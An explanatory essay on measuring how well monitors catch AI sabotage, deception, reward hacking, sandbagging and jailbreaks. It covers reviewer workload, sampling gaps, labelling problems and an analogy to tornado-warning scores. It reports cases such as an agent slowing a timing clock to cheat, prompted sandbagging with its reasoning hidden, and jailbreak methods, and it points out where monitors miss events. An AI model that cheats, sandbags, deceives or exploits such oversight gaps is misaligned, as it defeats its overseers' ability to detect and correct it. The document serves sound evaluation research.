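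Developers have a good reason to balance a test set, since at a prevalence of 0.1% they would have to collect about 50,000 runs to get 50 positives. But 50 negatives are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raised no alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Clean runs are usually easy to collect, so a developer can test 50 positives alongside several thousand negatives.

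### From alerts to reviewer hours

Developers check much of their agents' internal work after it is done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how this works at OpenAI and Anthropic. A monitoring model flags suspicious transcripts, then human reviewers judge the flagged activity and decide how to respond.

If agents complete N runs, a fraction π of which involve sabotage, a monitor with detection rate D and false alarm rate F sends reviewers N(πD + (1 − π)F) alerts. If a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a week and 0.1% involve sabotage, a monitor that detects 95% of the sabotage and flags 5% of the harmless runs produces 5,090 alerts, of which 95 are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 850 hours, or a full working week for 21 people.

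Actual alert volumes can be larger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its monitor of employees' Claude Code sessions flagged about 10,000 cases a week, although it ran on only a sample of the agents' actions. Reading them all at ten minutes each would occupy about 42 people. Instead, a second model removes common kinds of false positive and summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By the company's next report, about 50 cases a week went to manual review, according to ai.rud.is' account of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

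This filtering makes the workload manageable, but it also changes what the published detection rates mean. Anthropic tested the first monitor on synthetic attacks and reported detection rates of 91% (187 transcripts), 98% (46) and 100% (37), but it did not test the filter. If the filter discards half of the real attacks the monitor flags, at most about 46% of the attacks in the largest test would get past it. GovAI makes this criticism and recommends that companies also publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. OpenAI offers as evidence that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, but GovAI objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases.

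Adding a second check is still a good idea. If two checks each have 95% detection and 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent, a flag from both multiplies the odds that the event occurred by 19 × 19 = 361. At a prevalence of 0.1%, requiring both flags raises precision from 1.9% to 27% and lowers detection from 95% to 90%. Two models that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

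A detection rate also applies only to the runs a monitor reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In that traffic, a monitor with 91% detection catches sabotage confined to the last call of a run about 0.2% of the time. Earlier sabotage is more likely to be caught, because the monitor also reads what came before the sampled call. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models.

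Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch than a single act. Anthropic relies on this in its April update, arguing that a model willing to attack once would probably attack several times. If the whole system has an independent 10% chance of catching each attack, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. At 0.2% per attack, the chance is 4%.

### Tired and hurried reviewers

The detection rate of the whole system is the product of the rates at each stage. If the monitor flags 95% of events, the filter keeps 90% of those and the reviewer recognises 70% of the events the filter kept, the system detects 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 60%, of events.

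The share of malicious commands a reviewer catches depends on what the monitor sends. Anthropic says that even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task can get past employees who check commands before an agent runs them. It thinks the likely cause is that almost all such checks find nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis alerts. This explanation also fits the experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though that test did not measure how much of the failure came from fatigue.

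A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose reviewers have time to read 500 alerts a week carefully, and recognise 90% of the real events they read. The agents again complete 100,000 runs a week, 100 of them with sabotage:

| | Strict threshold | Lax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| Monitor's false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Alerts per week | 180 | 5,090 |
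| Share of alerts read | 100% | 9.8% |
| Sabotage that reviewers recognise | 72 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

With the lax threshold, the reviewers could instead skim all 5,090 alerts, with about a tenth of the time for each. They would have to recognise at least 76% of the real ones to catch as many as with the strict threshold.

Most of the loss in this example comes from picking alerts at random. If the reviewers read the highest-scoring alerts first, the 500 they read would include all 180 from the strict threshold, so they would find at least as much sabotage as they did with that threshold. This only works if the monitor gives graded scores.

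### When low precision is worth the cost

Axelsson's argument doesn't mean that a monitor with 1.9% precision is useless. If checking an alert costs little and a missed event costs a lot, reading 50 false alarms to find one act of sabotage is a bargain. Let c be the cost of reviewing an alert, L the loss that catching an event prevents, and r the share of real events that the reviewer recognises. Reviewing an alert pays if

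precision × r × L > c.

Suppose L = $100,000 and r = 70%. A person who spends ten minutes on each alert might cost $20 per alert, and an automated reviewer $0.10. For simplicity, we assume both recognise the same share of events.

| Prevalence | Precision | Expected loss prevented per alert | Worth $20? | Worth $0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | $1,306 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.19% | $133 | Yes | Yes |
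| 0.0002% | 0.0038% | $2.66 | No | Yes |

Automated review can make a search practical even when its first stage has very low precision, as a search by Anthropic shows. After finding that its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which would take one person more than 700 working years to read at ten minutes each. Claude reviewed them instead, and the search found the same four incidents that the company already knew about. But finding four known incidents again is weak evidence about how many unknown ones the search would catch.

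A search for rare events can also produce a manageable number of alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later search of those chats for harmful biological content, in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged only 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and only 62 did not come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful output). According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. People can easily read that many transcripts, even if all of them are false alarms.

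A developer who uses the cost argument to justify a lower threshold should apply it to the extra alerts, not to the average over all alerts. Moving from the strict threshold to the lax one adds 4,910 alerts and 15 real events, so the added alerts have a precision of 0.31%, compared with 1.9% for all alerts together. At the same L and r, each added alert prevents an expected loss of $214, compared with an average of $1,306 across all alerts. That still justifies spending $20 per added alert, but only if there are enough reviewers to read the extra alerts without neglecting the others.

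If the loss is large enough, the formula justifies far more review than anyone can do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reading a run picked at random prevents an expected loss of $70, so by this reasoning the company should read all 100,000 runs a week, which would take more than 400 people. Precision matters again once reviewers have no spare time, because each alert they read takes time away from reading something else that might have revealed a problem.

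The calculation also changes if the system acts on alerts without review. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. For an agent, c would include the work that each false alarm interrupts. Reviewing alerts afterwards avoids these interruptions, but Anthropic accepts that it is unsuitable for irreversible actions. For those, L is close to zero by the time a reviewer opens the transcript, however much damage the action did.

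## How the choice of positive and negative examples changes the result

The formulas for precision and reviewer hours assume that a monitor detects the same share of events in real use as in testing. A detection rate is an average over the test events the developer chose, so the two shares will match only if real events are about as hard to recognise as those test events.

Suppose a monitor detects 98% of obvious sabotage, such as deleting a security log, and 30% of subtle sabotage, such as weakening one condition in a long program. If a share w of the test events is obvious, the detection rate is

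D = w × 98% + (1 − w) × 30%.

| Test events | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 90% obvious, 10% subtle | 91% |
| 50% obvious, 50% subtle | 64% |
| 10% obvious, 90% subtle | 37% |

The monitor is identical in all three tests. If the developer publishes the two rates separately, readers can calculate D for any mix they expect, unless it includes a kind of sabotage that the test left out. Test sets often overrepresent obvious events, because people find and label those more easily, which makes the reported rate too high. A set that a red team built to evade monitors may give a lower rate than the monitor would achieve on everyday misbehaviour.

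### Which examples count as deception

It is hard to decide which examples count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. Their concern is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Whether an output fits that definition depends on the model's beliefs and aims, which a transcript doesn't directly show. They describe three kinds of behaviour that a labeller could mistake for strategic deception.

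Conditioned behaviour can resemble deliberate deception. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators, but by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also responding to a cue, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Other cases are less clear. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have given it a habit. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say that finding out would require further tests, such as changing what a model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes.

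Roleplay can also make an example's label doubtful. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent under the White House, gives it a security incident to hide and has the President ask about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded its denial with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Three of the four rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of real system prompts. This evidence is provisional because the question may have made the models suspicious.

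The third is a changed belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. A labeller who knows Gemini's real identity would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of its new identity, whereas telling it to stop roleplaying nearly always ended a MASK persona. The prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

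Mislabelled positives can bias a detection rate in either direction. When roleplay is labelled as deception, a detector that reacts to theatrical writing gets credit for flagging it, so its rate is too high. The rate is too low for a detector that reacts only to a real intention to deceive, because each roleplay example it correctly leaves unflagged counts as a miss. Suppose 40 of 100 examples labelled deceptive are genuine, and this second detector flags 36 of those and 6 of the other 60. Its reported detection rate is 42%, although it catches 90% of the genuine cases.

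### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think each is useful but not enough alone:

- Researchers could look for known falsehoods, meaning statements the model itself believes to be false, whatever its purpose. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the labeller still has to establish what the model believes, and whether a fictional character's lines count.
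- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is hard to dispute. But this method labels all deception that the model didn't write about as honest, so the test can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive.
- They could train a model to lie, or give it a known false belief by training it on invented documents. Training on lies may only produce a reflex, and the invented belief doesn't always take hold. Checking whether it did raises the original problem again, especially if the model has also learned to hide the belief.
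- They could study agents in natural settings, where an agent's actions may contradict its words. Real transcripts also leave room for more explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it possible that the models of 2025 didn't deceive strategically in such settings at all.
- They could train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody could show this without the labelled examples that are missing.

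The argument is strongest against claims to detect strategic deception and matters less for a monitor that checks whether a model's account of its work is accurate. When OpenAI disables a search tool and counts the answers that don't mention that it was unavailable, the label depends on a fact anyone can verify, whatever the model intended. Smith and colleagues accept that such targets are useful and harder to fake, though different from strategic deception.

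Existing tests also leave out some kinds of deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses on them. Most benchmarks therefore give such statements a weight of zero in the formula for D. Detection rates from these benchmarks probably overstate how well a monitor detects deception in general, because a misleading true statement passes a simple fact check.

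### Natural and prompted cheating

Cheating on a programming task is easier to label, but real examples are scarce. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. The dataset concentrates on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. In one case of reward hacking, an agent made the clock that timed its code run 1,000 times slower.

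| Part of MALT | Runs | How METR labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 103 | Searches, then manual review |
| Natural giving up early | 32 | Mostly earlier labelling, then manual review |
| Prompted sandbagging and related behaviour | 1,505 | Instructions to the model, then manual review |
| Clean, reviewed | 1,014 | Manual review |
| Clean, unreviewed | 8,229 | Presumed clean, with about 6% expected to be wrong |

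The table leaves out a few smaller categories, and some runs have more than one label. METR tested monitors that read a transcript in pieces and score each piece from 0 to 10. With 5% of clean runs falsely flagged, roughly the share METR's staff can review, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Their AUROCs were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

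The 87% detection rate comes from natural behaviour, but from only 103 runs. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 79% to 92%, and more than 40 of them come from a single model, OpenAI's o3. METR found the cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a model to classify transcripts. People then reviewed each one. A hack that barely changed the score and used none of the keywords was less likely to enter the dataset, so the detection rate for reward hacking in general is probably lower. But not every case in the dataset was easy to detect, since one monitor gave the run with the slowed clock a score of 0.

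The 78% figure mostly reflects prompted behaviour. METR searched for natural sandbagging but found only runs in which models gave up early or reasoned suspiciously about the task. About 97% of the runs with sandbagging-related labels come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had instructed to sandbag. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so another model edited the mentions out, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

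A saboteur that writes down its reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Hiding this reasoning made monitors noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, but made little difference for reward hacking, which also appears in the code. METR warns that agents might hide their behaviour better than the agents in these examples do, and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a single transcript.

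A classifier trained on MALT's prompted sandbagging and reviewed clean runs could score well by recognising which model wrote the transcript. The prompted sandbagging comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 988 of the 1,014 reviewed clean runs come from two later models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. METR's monitors could not have learned this shortcut from the runs because they were general-purpose models following a prompt.

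The expected label errors would lower the measured detection rate if METR used the unreviewed runs. A 6% error rate means about 494 of the 8,229 runs are mislabelled, which is more than all the natural examples METR identified. If all of these runs contain unnoticed misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would flag them all and appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate. To reduce that rate to 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the monitor missed a sixth of them. If the labelled events have similar scores, the monitor's detection rate would fall to about 83%. METR avoids this by testing monitors only on reviewed runs.

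### What counts as a successful jailbreak

A test of a jailbreak monitor needs a rule for deciding which attacks worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and applied three rules. The first counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences. The third asks Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows the share of requests for which each attack succeeded, averaged over the three models:

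| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive arguments | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the most successful attack by the first two rules and the least successful by the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The classifier accepts many more translations than Qwen3-30B does but none of the stories, so no rule is always the strictest. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the judges against independent human labels, so the table shows how much the rules disagree but not which is right.

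These rules decide which cases a monitor has to catch. Of the 150 combinations of request and model, the translation attack succeeded in 144 by the first rule and in 4 by the third. Suppose a monitor that reads replies flags those 4 cases and 7 of the other 140. Its detection rate is 100% by the third rule and 8% by the first. A loose definition of success therefore makes a good monitor of replies look bad. It would not lower the detection rate of a monitor that flags every prompt in Zulu, even if that monitor can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

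Allowing more attempts at each request also raises the reported success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the original requests 100 times each, without any attack, every request got at least one reply that passed the refusal-phrase rule. Only half of the requests had a successful reply when Qwen3-30B was the judge, and about 42% did in an informal reading by hand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and a rival 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

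Attack success rates can also be too low. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the best single version of an attack misses some prompts that other versions of the same attack can exploit, so its success rate understates what an attacker could achieve. A monitor tested on that version alone has not been tested on the others, so its detection rate could be too high or too low.

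### Mistakes by the judge

A judge's mistakes can create differences that don't exist. If an attack truly succeeds in a share α of cases, and the judge recognises a share T of the successes and wrongly accepts a share F of the failures, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate is

Tα + F(1 − α).

In one example, attackers break two systems equally often, half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each system correctly. The judge's true positive rate (T) is 76% and its false positive rate (F) is 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The reported attack success rates are therefore 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, although the true rate is 50% for both.

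Similar arithmetic applies to a monitor when the judge has chosen its positives. If only a share q of those positives are real events, and the monitor's alerts don't otherwise depend on the judge's mistakes, the measured detection rate is

qD + (1 − q)F,

where D and F are now the monitor's true detection and false-alarm rates. A monitor with D = 95% and F = 5% would appear to detect 77% of events if a fifth of the positives were mistakes.

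Requests can be mislabelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A monitor that correctly did not flag the two harmless requests could score a detection rate of at most 80% on those ten.

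### Can a monitor beat the model's own refusal?

Some developers hope to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, even when a jailbreak gets the model to answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open models. They treated each model's own refusals as a built-in monitor, counting the refusal of a harmful prompt as a hit and the refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm. Their test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, many of which looked like the other kind because of their wording or framing. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

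Each activation monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. One monitor, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. It caught 23% of the harmful prompts when it read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and 44% when it read them just before the model began its reply.

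Comparing 44% with 32% overstates the gain on a typical model. Both numbers are medians over the 15 models, and the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. Comparing Latent Guard with each model's own refusals gives a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard was clearly better on 12 models and clearly worse on none.

Part of the gain also comes from Mishra and colleagues identifying refusals by searching for phrases from a list. Another model read 135 replies that the search had counted as answers and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, harmless versions of what the user wanted, or refusals that didn't use the listed phrases. The search therefore understated how well the model's own refusals worked as a monitor. The size of this effect is unclear because the 135 replies weren't chosen from replies to prompts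 that Latent Guard had flagged. In a sample of 12 replies to flagged prompts, two were refusals, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright.

The average combines two kinds of positive with very different detection rates. In the typical model, the monitor flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered. At these rates, the monitor would detect 86% of the harmful prompts in a test where the model refused nine in ten of them, and 26% in a test where it refused one in ten. Detecting the answered prompts matters more, because a refusal has already prevented the harm.

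Mishra and colleagues conclude that just before the reply, the monitor mostly detects the model's inclination to refuse. Its output tracked the individual model's decisions even on prompts that other models were equally likely to refuse. Such a monitor can catch harmful requests that the model nearly refused, but it misses many of the same requests that the model fails to recognize as harmful. On three models, the researchers counted between 366 and 568 persuasively framed harmful requests that the model answered and Latent Guard missed at both positions.

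The mix of attacks also affects the comparison. The typical model refused 65% of harmful prompts with slang, misspellings or other surface changes, but only 5% of those wrapped in a persuasive argument. Most monitors that read the end of the instruction did worse than refusal on the first group and better on the second. A developer could therefore make either method look better by choosing which attacks to include.

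### Easy negatives

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones because they determine the threshold. If they are easy to classify, few of them score highly, and the developer can lower the threshold without exceeding the false-alarm limit. This raises the detection rate, even though the monitor is no better at separating harmful cases from confusing harmless ones. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test on very sick patients and healthy volunteers.

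Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on 2,000 examples of each class and set its threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts from the same sources as its training data. At that threshold, the probe caught 72% of the persuasively framed and 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless prompts with misleading wording or framing, while the models refused 4.5% of them.

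Even among hard negatives, the choice of type can reverse a result. The harmless test prompts included ordinary questions in the style of a jailbreak and ordinary requests with alarming words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The table shows how many more harmful prompts each monitor caught than the model's refusal did, when only the harmless prompts in the column heading determined the false-alarm budget:

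| Monitor | Both types | Jailbreak style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, end of instruction | −2.0 points | −7.9 points | +47.1 points |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | +7.4 points | +9.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | +6.8 points | +6.4 points | +3.1 points |

The probe appears to perform very well in the last column. Many of its harmless training examples came from collections of innocent requests that contain alarming words, so it had learned not to react to those words. With the threshold from that column, it flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 4% for refusal. A developer who tested the probe only on prompts with alarming words would have missed these false positives.

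Harder negatives are not always more realistic. Suppose only 1% of a service's harmless prompts were as confusing as those in this test. If the probe flagged 35% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate would be about 1.3%. A developer who set the threshold using only the confusing prompts would make it much stricter than this service needs, and would report a lower detection rate than the probe could achieve there. As with harmful events, the best solution is to publish the false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless example and weight the rates by how common each kind is. Matched clean runs, like those in StepShield, are a useful hard category because the agent works on the same task as in the harmful run.

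Clean examples that differ from a detector's training data can cause false alarms even if nobody designed them to be confusing. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used lie detectors to decide which of a model's responses needed a more careful and expensive review. They set thresholds to reach chosen detection rates of 60% to 99%. When the detector's training data didn't match the responses it had to judge, the false-alarm rate could become impractically high.

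### Excluding difficult cases

Developers often remove examples that don't fit neatly into either group. METR, for example, compared each behaviour only with clean runs in its main results. When it included other kinds of misbehaviour as negatives, performance fell, especially for reward hacking, because monitors looking for reward hacking also flagged sandbagging. Leaving those runs out therefore makes monitors look better at identifying a specific behaviour. But counting them as negatives can understate how well monitors catch misbehaviour in general, since a reviewer would probably want to see a sandbagging run even if it was flagged as reward hacking.

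Excluding ambiguous runs has a similar effect if they are also the ones a monitor finds hard. Suppose reviewers agree that 100 runs contain sabotage but can't agree on another 40. The monitor flags 95 of the clear runs and 20 of the disputed ones. Without the disputed runs, its detection rate is 95%. The developer can calculate how far those runs might change it:

- If the 20 flagged runs contain sabotage and the 20 unflagged ones don't, the rate is 115 ÷ 120 = 96%.
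- If only the 20 unflagged runs contain sabotage, it is 95 ÷ 120 = 79%.

The true rate must lie between 79% and 96%, and publishing that range is more informative than forcing a label onto every run. Excluding runs can also make the reported rate lower than the rate for all sabotage runs. This happens if a developer removes runs as too easy because the agent openly announces its sabotage.

### When the judge resembles the monitor

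A language model often supplies the labels in a test of another language model. If the two make similar mistakes, the judge leaves out the events that the monitor would have missed. Suppose 100 runs contain sabotage and the judge recognises it in 60. The table compares two monitors on those runs, in a test with 500 clean runs that the judge labels correctly:

| | Monitor similar to the judge | More independent monitor |
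|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 60 events the judge found | 57 | 54 |
| Flagged among the 40 events it missed | 8 | 30 |
| Reported detection rate | 95% | 90% |
| True detection rate | 65% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate added by the judge's misses | 1.5% | 5.6% |

The similar monitor gets the better score on both measures, although it catches far fewer events. The independent monitor's reported detection rate is also too high, but its extra detections count as false alarms. If the developer then raises its threshold to meet a false-alarm limit, the reported rate could fall below the true one. Labels based on a model's written reasoning have the same effect on deception detectors. A detector that looks for written plans to deceive scores better than one that also finds deception the model never wrote about.

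Using the same model to help build an attack and to judge it doesn't always inflate the attack's score. In the jailbreak study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B was the final judge and also helped to build two of the attacks. It rewrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which had the highest success rate of any attack with Qwen3-30B as judge (52.7%) but reached only 6.7% with the trained classifier. It also guided PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts after each attempt, but PAIR's success rate was lower with Qwen3-30B as judge (21%) than with the classifier (46%). The two judges differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much the overlap mattered, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge where possible.

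Developers can look for mistakes that the judge and the monitor share by having people label a random sample of runs, including some that neither model flagged. Reviewing only the runs where the two disagree would leave out the events that both missed.

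## How weather services score tornado warnings

Labelling is easier for tornado forecasters than for developers of AI monitors, because most tornadoes leave damage that people can inspect. But forecasters still need rules for what counts as a hit, and they have argued about those rules since 1884.

### Finley's forecasts

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day, he stated whether conditions in each district favoured tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results into one table, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same counts:

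| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803 = 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

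Finley's forecasts were much better than this comparison suggests. They caught 28 of the 51 cases with a tornado (55%), while 100 randomly placed tornado forecasts would have caught about two. Gilbert proposed a ratio that leaves out the correct silences. Forecasters now call it the critical success index (CSI):

CSI = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28 ÷ (28 + 23 + 72) = 0.23.

A forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets a CSI of zero. Gilbert also subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from the top and bottom of the fraction, which lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.22.

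Gilbert warned that the CSI depends on how common the event is. The invented monitor with 184 hits, 16 misses and 400 false alarms has a CSI of 0.31. With ten times as many clean runs, the same monitor would raise 4,000 false alarms and its CSI would drop to 0.04. The CSI always ranks monitors in the same order as F1, so the two share this weakness.

Later in 1884, the logician C. S. Peirce found a score without this problem. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible in some share of cases and guesses in the rest. That share equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which for Finley is 54.9% − 2.6% = 52.3%. The calculation resembles the correction for chance hits, and it needs a count of the cases without a tornado.

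Weather services usually publish the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, instead of the false-alarm rate. For Finley's forecasts, the ratio is 72 of 100 (72%), while the rate is 72 of 2,752 (2.6%).

### The National Weather Service's rules

Since October 2007, forecasters at the US National Weather Service have drawn each tornado warning as a polygon on a map, with a start and an end time. An instruction from the National Weather Service (2009) explains how to compare these warnings with confirmed tornadoes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, give the definitions behind the official yearly scores. The calculation has four steps:

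1. Assume that each tornado moved in a straight line at constant speed, and estimate its position every minute. A tornado that lasted from 1:00 to 1:05 has six positions.
2. Check whether a warning was in force at each position. The probability of detection is the share of positions under a warning, calculated for each tornado and then averaged over all tornadoes.
3. Check whether a tornado occurred anywhere inside each warning's area while the warning was in force. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings without one.
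4. Record how many minutes before each position the forecasters had issued the warning, or zero if no warning was in force. The official lead time is the average for each tornado, averaged over all tornadoes.

The targets are a probability of detection of at least 72%, a false-alarm ratio of at most 71% and a lead time of at least 13 minutes.

The probability of detection depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one tornado lasts a minute without a warning, and another lasts 20 minutes, 10 of them under a warning. The official probability of detection is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. Dividing the 10 warned minutes by the 21 total minutes would give 48%. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports a gap of about five percentage points for real tornadoes.

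### Why the rules need two tables

The probability of detection comes from a list of tornadoes, and the false-alarm ratio from a list of warnings. The two lists have different numbers of hits, because one warning can contain several tornadoes. Suppose forecasters issue ten warnings, four of which contain 12 tornadoes between them, and three more tornadoes strike outside any warning. If each tornado counts simply as warned or unwarned, the results are:

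| | Hits | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 12 warned | 3 unwarned | Probability of detection 80% |
| Warnings | 4 verified | 6 unverified | False-alarm ratio 60% |

Both scores make sense separately, but combining them causes trouble. The Weather Service calculates the CSI from the probability of detection (POD) and the false-alarm ratio (FAR):

CSI = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ POD + 1 ÷ (1 − FAR) − 1).

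In this example the official formula gives 0.36. Counting verified warnings as the hits gives 4 ÷ 13 = 0.31, and counting warned tornadoes gives 12 ÷ 21 = 0.57. Stumpf, Karstens and Rothfusz, in *Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, criticise the formula because its result does not match the CSI calculated from a single table. AI evaluations also mix units when they count hits per run and false alarms per step.

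Neither table has a cell for correct silences. Finley could count them because each of his forecasts covered one district for a fixed period. Modern forecasters issue no statement when they decide not to warn, so someone would have to decide how much quiet weather counts as one correct silence. If Finley had added 18 districts where tornadoes never occur, and correctly forecast none there, his false-alarm rate would have halved from 2.6% to 1.3%, while his false-alarm ratio would have stayed at 72%.

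Stumpf and colleagues suggest counting cases with no warning and no tornado only where radar shows a storm. This is sensible, but the score then depends on how a storm is defined. AI developers have an advantage because they can count the runs without misbehavior, but they can also lower the false-alarm rate by adding harmless runs that are unlikely to trigger the monitor.

### One tornado verifies the whole warning

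A warning of any size and duration counts as correct if a single tornado occurs within it. Stumpf and colleagues point out that a forecaster can therefore improve the scores by "casting a wide net". A larger warning catches more tornadoes and is more likely to contain at least one, and issuing it earlier increases the lead time. If no tornado comes, the warning counts as one false alarm, however many people it covered, and does not affect the average lead time.

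In an extreme case, forecasters could put a whole state under one warning from morning to midnight on a day with many tornadoes. They would get credit for detecting every tornado hours ahead, with no false alarms, but residents would learn almost nothing about where or when to take shelter. Similarly, a wide hit window lets a monitor score more hits by chance.

Brooks and Correia's data give no sign that forecasters exploited the rule by making warnings longer. The average warning shortened by about four minutes between 1986 and 2011, and by about four more in 2012. The National Weather Service also limits the incentive to exploit the rule. According to its *Verification* (2022), managers may treat scores as one sign of good or poor work, but the scores are not a criterion for rating individual forecasters. By contrast, an AI developer that publishes a monitor's detection rate usually benefits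 if the rate is high.

### The Tuscaloosa storm

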